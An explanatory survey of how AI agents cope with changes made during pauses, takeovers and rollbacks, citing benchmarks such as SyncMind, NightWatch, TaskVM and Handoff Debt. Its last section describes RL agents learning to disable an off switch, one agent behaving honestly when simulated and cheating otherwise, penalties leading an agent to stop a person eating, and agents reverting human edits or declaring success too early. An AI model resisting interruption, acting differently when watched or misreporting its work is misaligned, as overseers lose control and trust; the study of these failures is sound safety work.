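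The experiment used invented conversations in Chinese and tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the error rates may not carry over to other agents. But the explicit note had a consistent effect across all five models. The equivalent for a file would be a message that the file has changed since the agent read it. This would leave the model less to work out than a pair of timestamps would.

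### When an action fails

In *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents whose code had fallen behind the rest of a project. They took real Python projects and replaced one function with an older version from the project's history, so that a passing test now failed. In half the cases the outdated function was in the code under test, and in the other half it was in something that code depended on. The agent had 30 turns to find and repair the problem, and could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answer.

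Of 300 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 28% on its own and GPT-4o only 4%. With a colleague available, Claude repaired 34%, but it asked for help in fewer than 5% of its turns, and the other models asked even less. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 86% of cases when it received complete instructions. Those instructions covered the repair as well as the cause, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty lay in finding out what had changed. These are 2024 models, and today's would probably do far better.

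SyncMind measures recovery after an obvious failure, but a 90-second deadline calculated from the old timeout may not cause one during the task.

An agent may not reconsider its picture of the world even after an obvious failure. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of tool use in changing environments, found that agents often kept calling the same tools with similar arguments after the world had changed. One kept trying a blocked route. Others changed their plans but didn't check that the new ones met all the requirements. A sensible rule is to look again before repeating a failed action, since an identical second attempt provides little new information.

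A person's actions can also change something the agent can't see. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes telephone-support tasks in which the agent controls the customer's account and a simulated user controls the phone. If the user turns off airplane mode, the agent has to learn the result from the user. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone as well, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher.

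That gap is weaker evidence about silent changes than it might seem, because the user acts mainly when the agent asks and the two take turns, so the agent usually knows that a change is coming. Much of the difficulty is in giving clear instructions and interpreting the replies. The scores are also from 2025. Still, the test shows that an agent sometimes can't check again itself and has to ask the user to do it.

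### An alert, a comparison or a correction

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested how much help an agent needs once the software has detected a change. They used 40 questions whose answers depended on facts in local files. They put a false fact in a file, let the agent read it, and then immediately restored the original. An agent that relied on its first reading would probably give the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

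| What the software did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Added an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required the agent to view the exact differences | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected or removed the old text in the agent's record | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert worked when the agent responded by rereading a file. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22, the alert appeared only when the agent was already trying to answer, which may have been too late to affect its answer. Claude Code's note about changed files is an alert of this kind.

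Showing the differences was more reliable but used many tokens (the units of text a model processes). GLM 5.2 used about 663,000 across the 40 questions, compared with 390,000 for the last method, Concord. Concord links each piece of text in the agent's record to the file it came from. If the file changes slightly, Concord updates the text. If it changes a lot, Concord removes the text and prompts the agent to read the file again. Either way, the old value can no longer distract the model from the new one.

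The perfect scores come from a small, controlled test. Concord's prototype detects only writes made through its own patch tool, so it would miss changes a person saves. It also doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions based on the old text. For example, it could change the timeout in the agent's record from 30 to 60 but leave the 90-second deadline in the agent's plan.

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) addresses this by judging a decision when the agent carries it out, and by recording in advance what new information would matter to the decision. For example, when the agent chooses the 90-second deadline, it could note that it should reconsider the decision if the timeout changes. The software could then watch for that change while the agent does other work.

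### Between looking and clicking

Even an agent's latest screenshot may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. An agent that operates a computer typically takes a screenshot, reasons about it, clicks, waits for a fixed time and takes another screenshot. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between looking and acting in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. If a dialog box opens during that gap, the agent may click on it instead of the button underneath.

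If the fixed wait after a click is too short, the agent sees a page that is still loading. A wait that is too long wastes time, and the agent may miss a message that appears only briefly.

NightWatch adds a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to monitor the screen while the main agent reasons or waits. The software samples the screen ten times a second and calls this model mainly when enough pixels have changed. For fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, the model outputs a probability for each answer. The system then applies simple rules to choose what to do.

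| Action | When | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the agent reasons | At least a 50% probability of a new dialog, error or page | Cancels the reasoning and starts again from the current screen |
| Void | Just before the agent acts | At least an 80% probability that the target has gone, changed or become covered, or that a new dialog has appeared | Discards the action and lets the agent choose again |
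| Wake | After the agent acts | No significant change for 0.3 seconds, at least a 99% probability that the screen has settled, and less than 50% that it is loading | Gives the agent a new screenshot |

In one color-matching game, the agent decided to click a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The watcher gave a 97% probability that the target was no longer there, so NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square. The agent then chose the correct square.

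Su, Shao and colleagues ran 100 OSWorld tasks three times each, with MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the main agent. NightWatch reduced the time spent outside the agent's own reasoning from 197 to 133 seconds per task. Total time fell by only 8%, because the agent spent most of it reasoning. The share of actions taken after a significant screen change fell from 17.4% to 8.3%, but most of those changes were away from the point of the action. The share taken after a significant change at that point fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. Success was about the same, at 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it.

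On 49 web tasks with faster-changing pages, NightWatch raised MiMo's success rate from 39.5% with an ordinary fixed wait to 44.2%, but a smaller agent, Qwen3.8-27B, stayed at 34.7%. The improvement with MiMo is uncertain, because the fixed wait scored only 33.3% when it was rebuilt in NightWatch's own control software, and that 6.2-point difference is larger than the gain. The evidence for voiding outdated clicks is clearer, since removing that feature raised the share of actions whose target had changed from 3.6% to 15.9%.

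Each false alarm throws away reasoning that was still valid. On recorded screens, the chosen wake threshold fired too early at 1 of 201 moments when the screen hadn't settled, and correctly at 183 of 196 when it had. The paper gives no comparable rate for unnecessary interrupts or voids. These can't have wasted much time on OSWorld, where the total reasoning discarded, rightly or wrongly, averaged 2.5 seconds per task. On the web tasks, NightWatch interrupted about twice per task, so errors there could matter more.

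PUSV, an earlier and cruder method, compares pixels before each click and rejects the click if too many have changed. On the web tasks with MiMo, it scored 33.3%, below the 39.5% the agent scored with no watcher. Su, Shao and colleagues attribute this mostly to false alarms from live dashboards and brief notifications, where the pixel check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong.

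None of these tests included a person using the same computer. If someone filled in the field that the agent was about to click, NightWatch might well discard the click. If they changed a number elsewhere on the page, NightWatch wouldn't interrupt the agent, because its rules respond to new dialogs, errors and pages, not to ordinary content changes. The agent might see the new number in its next screenshot, but NightWatch can't detect changes to files or pages that aren't on the screen. The last check takes about a quarter of a second, and a change could still go unnoticed in the short gap after it.

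### What to leave to the model

Software outside the model should do most of the detection. A model can't observe anything between its calls, and these experiments give little reason to trust it to guess when to look. For files, an outside program can record what the agent has read, compare hashes before each model call and replace text that is out of date. For a live screen, a small watcher is a reasonable substitute, though it will sometimes be wrong. Where neither is possible, as with a slow website or a customer's phone, the agent needs a rule for when to look again or ask.

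The model still has to decide what a change means. A hash can show that the configuration file is different, but not that 60 seconds makes the planned deadline too short. The model also has to investigate surprising results that no watcher was set up to detect. Better detection doesn't guarantee a good response. Tan and colleagues sent a message with each edit in SWE-Touch, but some agents still kept the mistaken code or replaced it without testing the result properly.

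## What an agent must check before it resumes

An agent that knows the world has changed must still work out which of its remaining steps make sense. The person may have completed some and made others impossible. Robotics researchers faced the same problem around 1970, because a robot's actions often had unexpected results, and their solution is still useful for software agents.

### Finding the part of the plan that still works

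At the Stanford Research Institute, a program called STRIPS planned the actions of a mobile robot named Shakey, which could push boxes from room to room. For each action, STRIPS had a list of what had to be true beforehand, what the action would make true and what it would make false. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. According to *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971), PLANEX executed only the part of the plan that was still necessary.

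Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain how PLANEX found that part. They stored each plan in a triangle table, with a column and a row for each action. An action's column lists the facts it makes true and carries them down the table for as long as later actions leave them true. An action's row marks the facts it relies on, including any that were true before the plan began. From the table, PLANEX can work out what the rest of the plan needs:

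conditions for resuming at step *i* = everything that step *i*, the later steps and the goal rely on, except what those steps will make true in time

Fikes and colleagues call this set of conditions a kernel. After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the goal is already true, it stops. Otherwise, it resumes at the latest step whose kernel is true, so it skips work that has become unnecessary and repeats an action that failed. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan. In one imagined case, the plan is for the robot to push a box under a window and climb on it, but another box is already there. Because the stored plan requires only that some box be under the window, PLANEX uses that one and continues to the next step.

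Making a new plan after every action would also have dealt with surprises, but it required too much computation at the time. A language model does something close to this because it chooses each action afresh, but it relies on a record that may be out of date. A list of conditions shows which parts of that record the agent needs to check. Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, later proposed basing a general robot programming language on the idea, whose rationale "still seems relevant".

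### A release with one step done and another broken

Suppose an agent has to publish version 2.1 of a program. It plans to run the tests, raise the version number from 2.0 to 2.1, build a package with the script `package.sh`, and upload it to a server. After the tests pass, a person pauses the agent, changes the version number to 2.1, and replaces `package.sh` with a new script, `release.sh`. Then they tell the agent to continue.

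| Resume at | What must already be true | Is it true now? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to do | Version 2.1 is on the server | No |
| Uploading | A package of version 2.1 exists, and the agent can log in to the server | No, there is no package |
| Building | The tests have passed, the version is 2.1, `package.sh` exists, and the agent can log in | No, `package.sh` is gone |
| Raising the version | The tests have passed, the version is 2.0, `package.sh` exists, and the agent can log in | No, the version is 2.1 and `package.sh` is gone |
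| Testing | The version is 2.0, `package.sh` exists, and the agent can log in | No, for the same reasons |

If the person had changed only the version number, the agent could have gone straight to building. But no row is true, so the agent needs a new plan. Fikes and colleagues note that a few extra steps are usually enough to get back to the old plan. Here, the agent can build the package with `release.sh` and then upload it as before.

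An agent that resumed where it stopped would make mistakes immediately. If its command for raising the version adds 0.1 to the current number, the release becomes 2.2. The build then fails because `package.sh` is missing, and the agent may try to fix this by recreating the script that the person deliberately removed.

The table is reliable only if the information behind it is accurate and complete. PLANEX checks conditions against the robot's model of the world, so the agent has to update its own model first. A recorded condition such as "the tests have passed" may also be out of date if the person changed the code during the pause. It would be better to record the hash of the files the tests passed on, so that the agent can compare it with the current hash. STRIPS had a complete description of every action, but a language model usually has to write its own list of conditions and may leave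 one out.

### Seven things to do before continuing

The same reasoning suggests a general procedure for resuming a task.

1. Settle any actions still in flight. If a command finishes after the agent has looked at the files, the agent's new snapshot is already out of date.
2. Look again at everything the remaining steps depend on. After a takeover, the agent shouldn't wait for an alert, because alerts cover only what the software monitors.
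3. Compare the new state with the snapshot from before the pause. Current values keep the agent from acting on old ones, but it takes a comparison to reveal what happened in between.
4. Attribute each change to the person, another program or the agent's own unfinished commands. The agent should clean up after itself, but a change that looks like damage may be the person's work.
5. Test what the remaining plan needs, starting from the goal. An agent that starts from the point where it stopped may repeat work that the person has finished.
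6. Revise the plan, along with any notes and calculations based on old values, such as the 90-second deadline.
7. Ask if the person's intent is unclear. Someone who replaces a build script may want the agent to use the new one, or may not want a release until they have finished working on it.

Whether the agent needs to ask before it resumes depends on its next step. It can try the new script to build a package without asking, because building is harmless, but it should ask before uploading, because that makes the release public. Whether it should keep an edit that conflicts with its instructions is a separate question.

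None of this has to take long. If nothing has changed during a short pause, the agent can carry on as planned.

The agent must settle its actions first because stopping its output doesn't stop what it has already started. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a person can cut off a voice assistant's speech while a side effect is still pending. It also notes that few tests check the state of the task after an interruption. One that does, *IHBench* (2026), interrupts voice agents partway through business procedures such as verifying an account. Each stage has its own conditions for skipping it and its own rules for handling failure, an arrangement similar to the triangle table. According to the survey, models with private weights recovered better than those with public ones.

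*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple safeguard for actions that the agent has chosen but not yet sent. Its system, TaskVM, divides the task into numbered periods and starts a new one when the person pauses the agent and changes something. If the model then returns an action it chose in an earlier period, TaskVM discards it. The safeguard does not address actions that the agent has already sent.

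### A payment with an unknown outcome

Suppose an agent sends a request to pay a $400 invoice, and a person pauses the agent before the reply arrives. The request may have failed, it may have gone through, or the payment service may still be processing it. If the agent assumes the request failed and sends another, the supplier may receive $800, and if it assumes success, the supplier may receive nothing. AI Engineer's *harness engineering* describes a record in which an operation can remain "unresolved" after the attempt ends, so the software doesn't falsely mark it as failed.

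An idempotency key makes it safe to send a request again. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a timeout to 60 is idempotent, but adding 30 to it isn't, and neither is an ordinary payment. Before sending the payment request, the agent's software generates a unique key, saves it and attaches it to the request. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

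The software has to save the key somewhere that survives the interruption. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested a closely related feature, a stable identity for each tool call that lets an agent resume the call after a brief interruption. In 72 matched pairs of runs, the agent always recovered with this feature and never without it. When the running program lost its memory, the agent likewise always recovered if the call's state was saved outside the program, and never if it wasn't. These results show that each feature works against the failure it was designed for, but not how often such failures occur.

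A key doesn't solve every problem a takeover can cause. If the person paid the invoice by hand during the pause, their payment has a different key or none, and the service will treat the agent's request as a new one. If the person paused the agent to prevent the payment, resending the request could cause it. The agent should therefore ask the service what happened to the first request and look up the invoice before it resends anything.

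### How much history to hand over

Sometimes a new session or a different model resumes the task and needs an account of the work so far. *ContinuityBench* tests how much this account should include. It runs an agent on a task without interruption, then interrupts other runs at controlled points and resumes them from the partly completed state. The resuming agent receives no history, a structured summary, or a summary plus the full list of past actions.

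With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both now old, interruption reduced average success across three sets of tasks from 41.7% to 28.0%. Agents did better with the summary alone than with the summary and the full history in 11 of 18 comparisons. This is weak evidence that less history is better, since chance alone would produce 11 or more about a quarter of the time, but it suggests that adding the full history doesn't always help. Some of the agents that failed had followed the fuller history too closely.

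The full history helped more in a larger coding experiment. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks, such as after its first edit or first test result. A successor agent then continued from the same files, with or without an account of the earlier work. The table shows how often three successors ended with a correct solution.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
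|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| Files and the full event log | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Files and a written summary | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

These rates make resuming look easier than it was, because 61 of the 181 interrupted tasks were already solved and the successor only had to avoid breaking them. In the 110 cases where work remained, successors given only the files finished 14–24% of the tasks, and those given the most helpful account finished 24–28%.

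The savings in effort were clearer, as successors with the full log needed 57–59% fewer steps than those with the files alone. The log made the first prompt about nine times as long as the summary did, but it reduced the total text the model had to process because the successor spent less time rediscovering what had happened. Files alone were least adequate after a failed test, when the successor couldn't tell what the earlier agent had tried or why.

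The two experiments used different tasks and models, which may explain why their results conflict. KC and Budathoki also told successors to treat the history as evidence about the past and to check the files before relying on it. That instruction would be even more important after a takeover. In their experiment, the files didn't change between the two agents, so nothing in the log was out of date. A log from before a person's edits would contain old values, and a longer log would probably contain more of them. A sensible handoff would include a short summary and a list of what changed during the interruption, and let the agent search the full log.

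### When the agent reads an update but doesn't apply it

Zou and colleagues describe an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university. It had already entered a starting point on a map website when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent took in the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edited the field, had the website recalculate the route and then answered. The user had changed only the goal, but the change made the agent's earlier work on the page wrong.

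In InterruptBench, a set of web tasks with corrections partway through, agents made most of their progress soon after a correction. When the correction added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after 10 further actions and about 55% after 30. An agent that hasn't adapted by then may have misunderstood the update, so it could be better to stop and ask than to keep trying. Runs that failed both with and without the correction also tended to use much more text after receiving it, which suggests long but unproductive replanning.

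The researchers also spread the missing information over as many as three messages. Opus's success rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with all three, mainly because it was getting the information it needed. It had reached roughly 55% when a single message added everything at once. Several partial corrections may be harder to combine than one complete correction, although the types of correction also differed. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on only one fewer task after the third message than after the second.

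A model can also register an update and reject it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, an earlier experiment without files or tools. They changed a detail in math and programming problems, let a model start reasoning, and then inserted the correction it needed to reach the right answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late. When it came 30% of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved "self-doubt", meaning the model treated the correction as doubtful and continued with the original problem.

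Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of math questions and reduced it on harder math and programming tasks. With the sentence added, continuing from the interruption also usually took less reasoning than starting again. The main tests used small open models that are now old, so the error rates probably don't apply to current agents. But the result supports identifying who made a change before revising a plan, since a model may be more willing to accept a change when it knows who made it.

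### Why rolling back is risky

When a resumed task goes wrong, it is tempting to return to a checkpoint. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, explain why this can create a situation that never existed before. A checkpoint covers only some components of the system. After a rollback, the agent continues from

(covered components at the time of the checkpoint, other components in whatever state they are in, the outside world as it is now)

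Suppose the software saves the agent's record and all the project files at 10:00, just before the release. The agent uploads version 2.1 at 10:05, the person corrects the release notes at 10:10, and someone rolls the system back at 10:15.

| Component | Dates from | Condition after the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's record | 10:00 | Version 2.1 still needs uploading |
| Project files | 10:00 | The person's correction is gone |
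| Server | 10:15 | Version 2.1 is already public |

The agent may now upload the release again, without the correction. The record and the files match the checkpoint, but the record no longer matches what is on the server.

Products differ in what they save. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the agent's progress but not the files. If a user returns to an earlier point, it runs the later steps again, including their tool calls. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project files and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. If the user restores only the files, the history still describes work that is no longer there. Restoring only the history leaves changes in the files that the agent has no record of. E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its memory and running programs, but restoring it doesn't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent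 email.

Restoring a full snapshot of the files can erase everything the person has done since it was taken. Undoing only the agent's changes is safer, but it requires a record of who changed what. If that isn't possible, the software should at least save a copy of the current files before restoring the snapshot, so that the person can recover their work. After any rollback, the agent should go through the whole procedure for resuming, because a rollback, like a takeover, changes the environment the agent works in.

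*SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, restores a checkpoint and then compares tool outputs, database values and file hashes with the saved ones. The model can act only if they match. The test also distinguishes restoring a checkpoint from replaying the agent's later actions, because a replayed command that depends on the network may give a different result.

Many applications have no checkpoints, so the agent would have to undo its mistakes through its own actions. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces RETRACE, a test of how well agents do this. The researchers took tasks that an agent had completed, returned to a point partway through, and deliberately introduced an error. The agent then had to restore the earlier state. The researchers checked the result by comparing the screens and replaying the rest of the original actions to see whether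 the task still succeeded. The replay can reveal differences that a screenshot would miss, such as a changed settings file.

Agents rarely tried to restore the earlier state unless they were given that goal. Giving them the goal explicitly raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points, but even then none of them recovered reliably. When recovery attempts were added to ordinary tasks, success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically to operate computers. Each setting was run only twice, and most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

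Bang and colleagues tested how agents recover from their own errors. In one case, an agent had been choosing a font from a menu, but after an imperfect recovery, a terminal window covered the screen. The agent assumed it was back where it wanted to be and scrolled down to look for Times New Roman. Checking the screen again would have shown that the menu wasn't there. An agent could make the same mistake after a person intervenes, if it assumes that the person left everything as it was.

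### Keeping desired and observed values side by side

TaskVM, the system that discards outdated actions, also changes how the agent and the person keep track of the task. It shows what the person wants, what must stay as it is and what the applications currently display, rather than relying mainly on a list of steps. For the release, it might show the following.

| Item | Desired | Preserve | Observed |
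|---|---|---|---|
| Version number in the project | 2.1 | | 2.1 |
| Latest version on the server | 2.1 | | 2.0 |
| Timeout | | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

The remaining work is the difference between the desired and observed values. If the person has already changed the version number, that row needs no action, regardless of how the agent had planned to change it. The task is complete only if the observed values match both the desired and the preserved ones. When someone else changes a value during the task, TaskVM marks the conflict and leaves it for the person to resolve.

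In TaskVM, the agent can't declare its own work finished. A separate verifier, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, checks new screenshots for the intended change and for unwanted changes to protected items. TaskVM also labels actions by how far it can undo them. It can clear a draft, but it can only follow a mistaken message with a correction, and it can't reverse a completed payment.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks that included interruptions, conflicts and changed goals. All three agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. The simpler agents often declared success too early or changed neighboring fields by mistake. A lead of three or four tasks is small, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as either simpler agent. Because the verifier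 uses the same model as the agent, it may make some of the same mistakes.

In one study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs through TaskVM and through a chat window. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM and two used it in chat. But with each interface, 18 of 35 scored interventions had succeeded by the end of the task.

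Nobody succeeded with both interfaces, though about nine people would be expected to if success with one were independent of success with the other. The paper attributes the pattern to how individuals intervened, but a split this clean looks more like an effect of which tasks people received or in what order. These results therefore can't show whether TaskVM helps people intervene. The ratings show that people felt more in control and trusted the agent more, which is useful only if the display is reliable.

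TaskVM deliberately uses only information that a person could see on the screen, so that it can work with ordinary applications. Its display can therefore miss important changes. In the release example, it could show the new version number if the file was open, but it might not show that `package.sh` was missing. An agent working on code would need to add file hashes and test results to the observed column, and someone would still have to think to list the build script.

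## Why an agent might resist or undo an intervention

An agent may change a timeout back to 30 even after reading that a person changed it to 60. A program built to keep a setting at a fixed value will do this without any motive, simply because the value has moved. An agent that learns from rewards can also acquire an incentive to avoid interruptions or reverse their effects, depending on how it learns.

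### An autopilot that trimmed against its pilots

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. According to *Causes* (1996), a chapter of the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official report, the first officer accidentally triggered a lever that selected go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The plane rose above its planned path. The crew then switched on the autopilots with go-around mode still selected, and the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to bring the plane back down.

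The wheel moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The autopilot can also tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface in front of it. The first officer used the elevator to push the nose down while the autopilot tilted the stabilizer to bring it up. The NTSB (1994), the US transport safety agency, reported that the stabilizer moved for 18 seconds until it reached its limit. When the captain took over and added thrust to abandon the landing, the nose rose to 52 degrees and the plane stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

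The flight data showed no failure in the engines, structure or flight controls. The autopilot's information was up to date, but it was still carrying out the go-around, and it countered the pilot's push as it would have countered a gust of wind. At greater heights, a push of about 33 pounds would have disconnected it, but below 1,500 feet in go-around mode it stayed connected and trimmed the stabilizer the opposite way, without the sound that accompanied trimming by hand. The NTSB thought the accident would probably not have happened if the push had disconnected the autopilot or an alert had told the crew that the stabilizer was moving. The Japanese investigators listed twelve contributing factors, including the crew's poor understanding of the override and a software modification that the airline hadn't yet installed.

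The flight data in the commission's full *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) also show that the stabilizer was still at its limit when the captain took over, although the autopilot was already off. Stopping an automatic system doesn't reverse what it did to counter the person. The report recommended that the crew be able to take safe control of the plane at any height by pushing hard enough. The equivalent for a software agent would be to stop work on anything the person starts changing, instead of continuing until they pause it.

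### Deployment software that restores the old value

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, works partly like the autopilot. Engineers declare the configuration they want, and programs called controllers repeatedly compare it with the live system and correct any differences. This is useful when a program crashes and needs restarting. But suppose the declared timeout is 30 and an engineer raises it to 60 in the live system to end an outage. A controller that enforces the declared value will change it back to 30. To make the fix last, the engineer has to change the declaration too.

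Several tools may also write to the same settings, and one can silently overwrite another's work, as LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) explains. One remedy is field ownership, in which the server records which person or program manages each setting, or field. Kubernetes (2020) introduced this to detect when two parties try to change the same field.

In the outage example, the server records the engineer as the owner of the timeout. When the deployment tool next applies its configuration with a timeout of 30, the server reports a conflict and rejects the change. The tool can then give up its claim to the timeout, adopt the engineer's value of 60 and share ownership, or force its own value through. According to the official Kubernetes documentation, *Server-Side Apply*, two parties that apply the same value share ownership of the field, and either one causes a conflict if it later tries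 to change that value.

When each field of an object can have its own owner, people and programs can manage different parts of the same object. Strimzi (2026), which makes software for running the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, describes a case in which its controller owns one label-like annotation on a service and someone else adds another. The controller can keep its own annotation up to date without deleting the other one. In a post published by Kubernetes (2022), the developer of a deployment tool recalled that the tool used to be unable to choose, field by field, which outside changes to overwrite and which to leave.

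Unlike a version check, an ownership check would also stop an agent that has read the person's 60 from changing it back to 30.

This protection depends on when a controller may force a change. The blog post *server side apply* quotes official advice that controllers should always force conflicts on the objects they manage. This makes sense for a program that runs unattended and can't negotiate, but the controller still overwrites the engineer's 60. Ownership then mainly helps people find out what happened. That is still an improvement, because GoLinuxCloud's *Server-Side Apply (SSA) in Kubernetes Operators* notes that without it, a controller's claim to a field exists only in its code, where other people can't see it.

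Ownership would be harder to apply to the files a coding agent edits, because paragraphs and functions move, split and merge, unlike the named settings in a configuration file. An agent could also leave the person's timeout unchanged but cancel its effect with a setting in another file.

### When the agent learns from being stopped

In reinforcement learning, interruptions can change which actions appear to pay. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. The short route passes through a workshop, where a person stops the robot half the time because someone is using a saw. A stopped run earns nothing, so the averages are

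short route = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5

long route = 8

A robot that learns from these totals comes to prefer the long route, although the designer still considers the short one better. With these rewards, stopping more than one run in five is enough to change its preference.

Avoiding the workshop does little harm. But if the robot can also disable its stop button by giving up 1 point, the short route then earns 9 points, so the same learning process favors disabling the button.

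*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims for agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. It defines an agent as safely interruptible if the agent still learns, after repeated interruptions, to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior and not as part of the task. In the workshop, the robot's record shows that it took the action "stop", not that it took the action "continue" and earned nothing. Whether this solves the problem depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate towards

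reward + γ · value of the next action

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action available, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the two algorithms arrive at different values for the short route.

| Algorithm | "Continue" in the workshop | "Stop" in the workshop | Short route | Long route | Choice |
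|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 0 | 10, the better of the two | 8 | Short |
| Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 5, the average of what happens | 8 | Long |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. This requires the chance that an interruption takes effect to start below 100%, though it can rise towards 100% over time. They also proved that standard Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but that it becomes so with a small change: when the agent is interrupted, the learning update uses an action the agent might have chosen itself instead of the one imposed on it.

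However, an agent that ignores interruptions won't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is shut down at 2 a.m. every night and should leave its tasks in good order beforehand. They think this case may need a completely different solution. Preparation matters for coding agents because a person who takes over wants a program that runs.

### Four algorithms and an off switch

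An agent's executed action can differ from the one it chose, for example because someone interrupts it or because a robot's motors are damaged. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tests four algorithms in small grid worlds. In one world, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and it has trouble reaching the goal.

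| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of each whole policy | Yes | No |

None of the four algorithms behaved well in both worlds. Those that ignored changes to their actions left the off switch alone, but for the same reason they ignored the effects of the whisky. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the outcome depends on the exact objective the algorithm pursues. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does, but virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still behaves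 like Q-learning. A designer could get both cases right by recording the supervisor's stop as a changed action and the drunkenness as a fact about the world.

In a further experiment, the agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor simulated its behavior and made it abort if it cheated in the simulation. Q-learning cheated in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy learned to be honest in the simulation and cheat in the real task, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that ignored oversight arguably preferable, despite their lower reward, because their behavior made the flaw obvious.

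### Penalties that make an agent undo people's changes

Designers can also create an incentive to undo people's work while trying to make an agent careful. To discourage a robot from breaking a vase on its way across a room, they can subtract a penalty for changing its surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β · (difference between the current state and a baseline)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that a great deal depends on the baseline.

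An agent can be penalised for how much the world differs from a baseline, and the obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. In one test of this baseline, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who would eat it at the end of the belt. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but under two of the three ways of measuring the difference, it took the sushi off the belt. Eating can't be undone, so the agent avoided a penalty by preventing the person from eating. The third measure gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did, so interfering didn't help.

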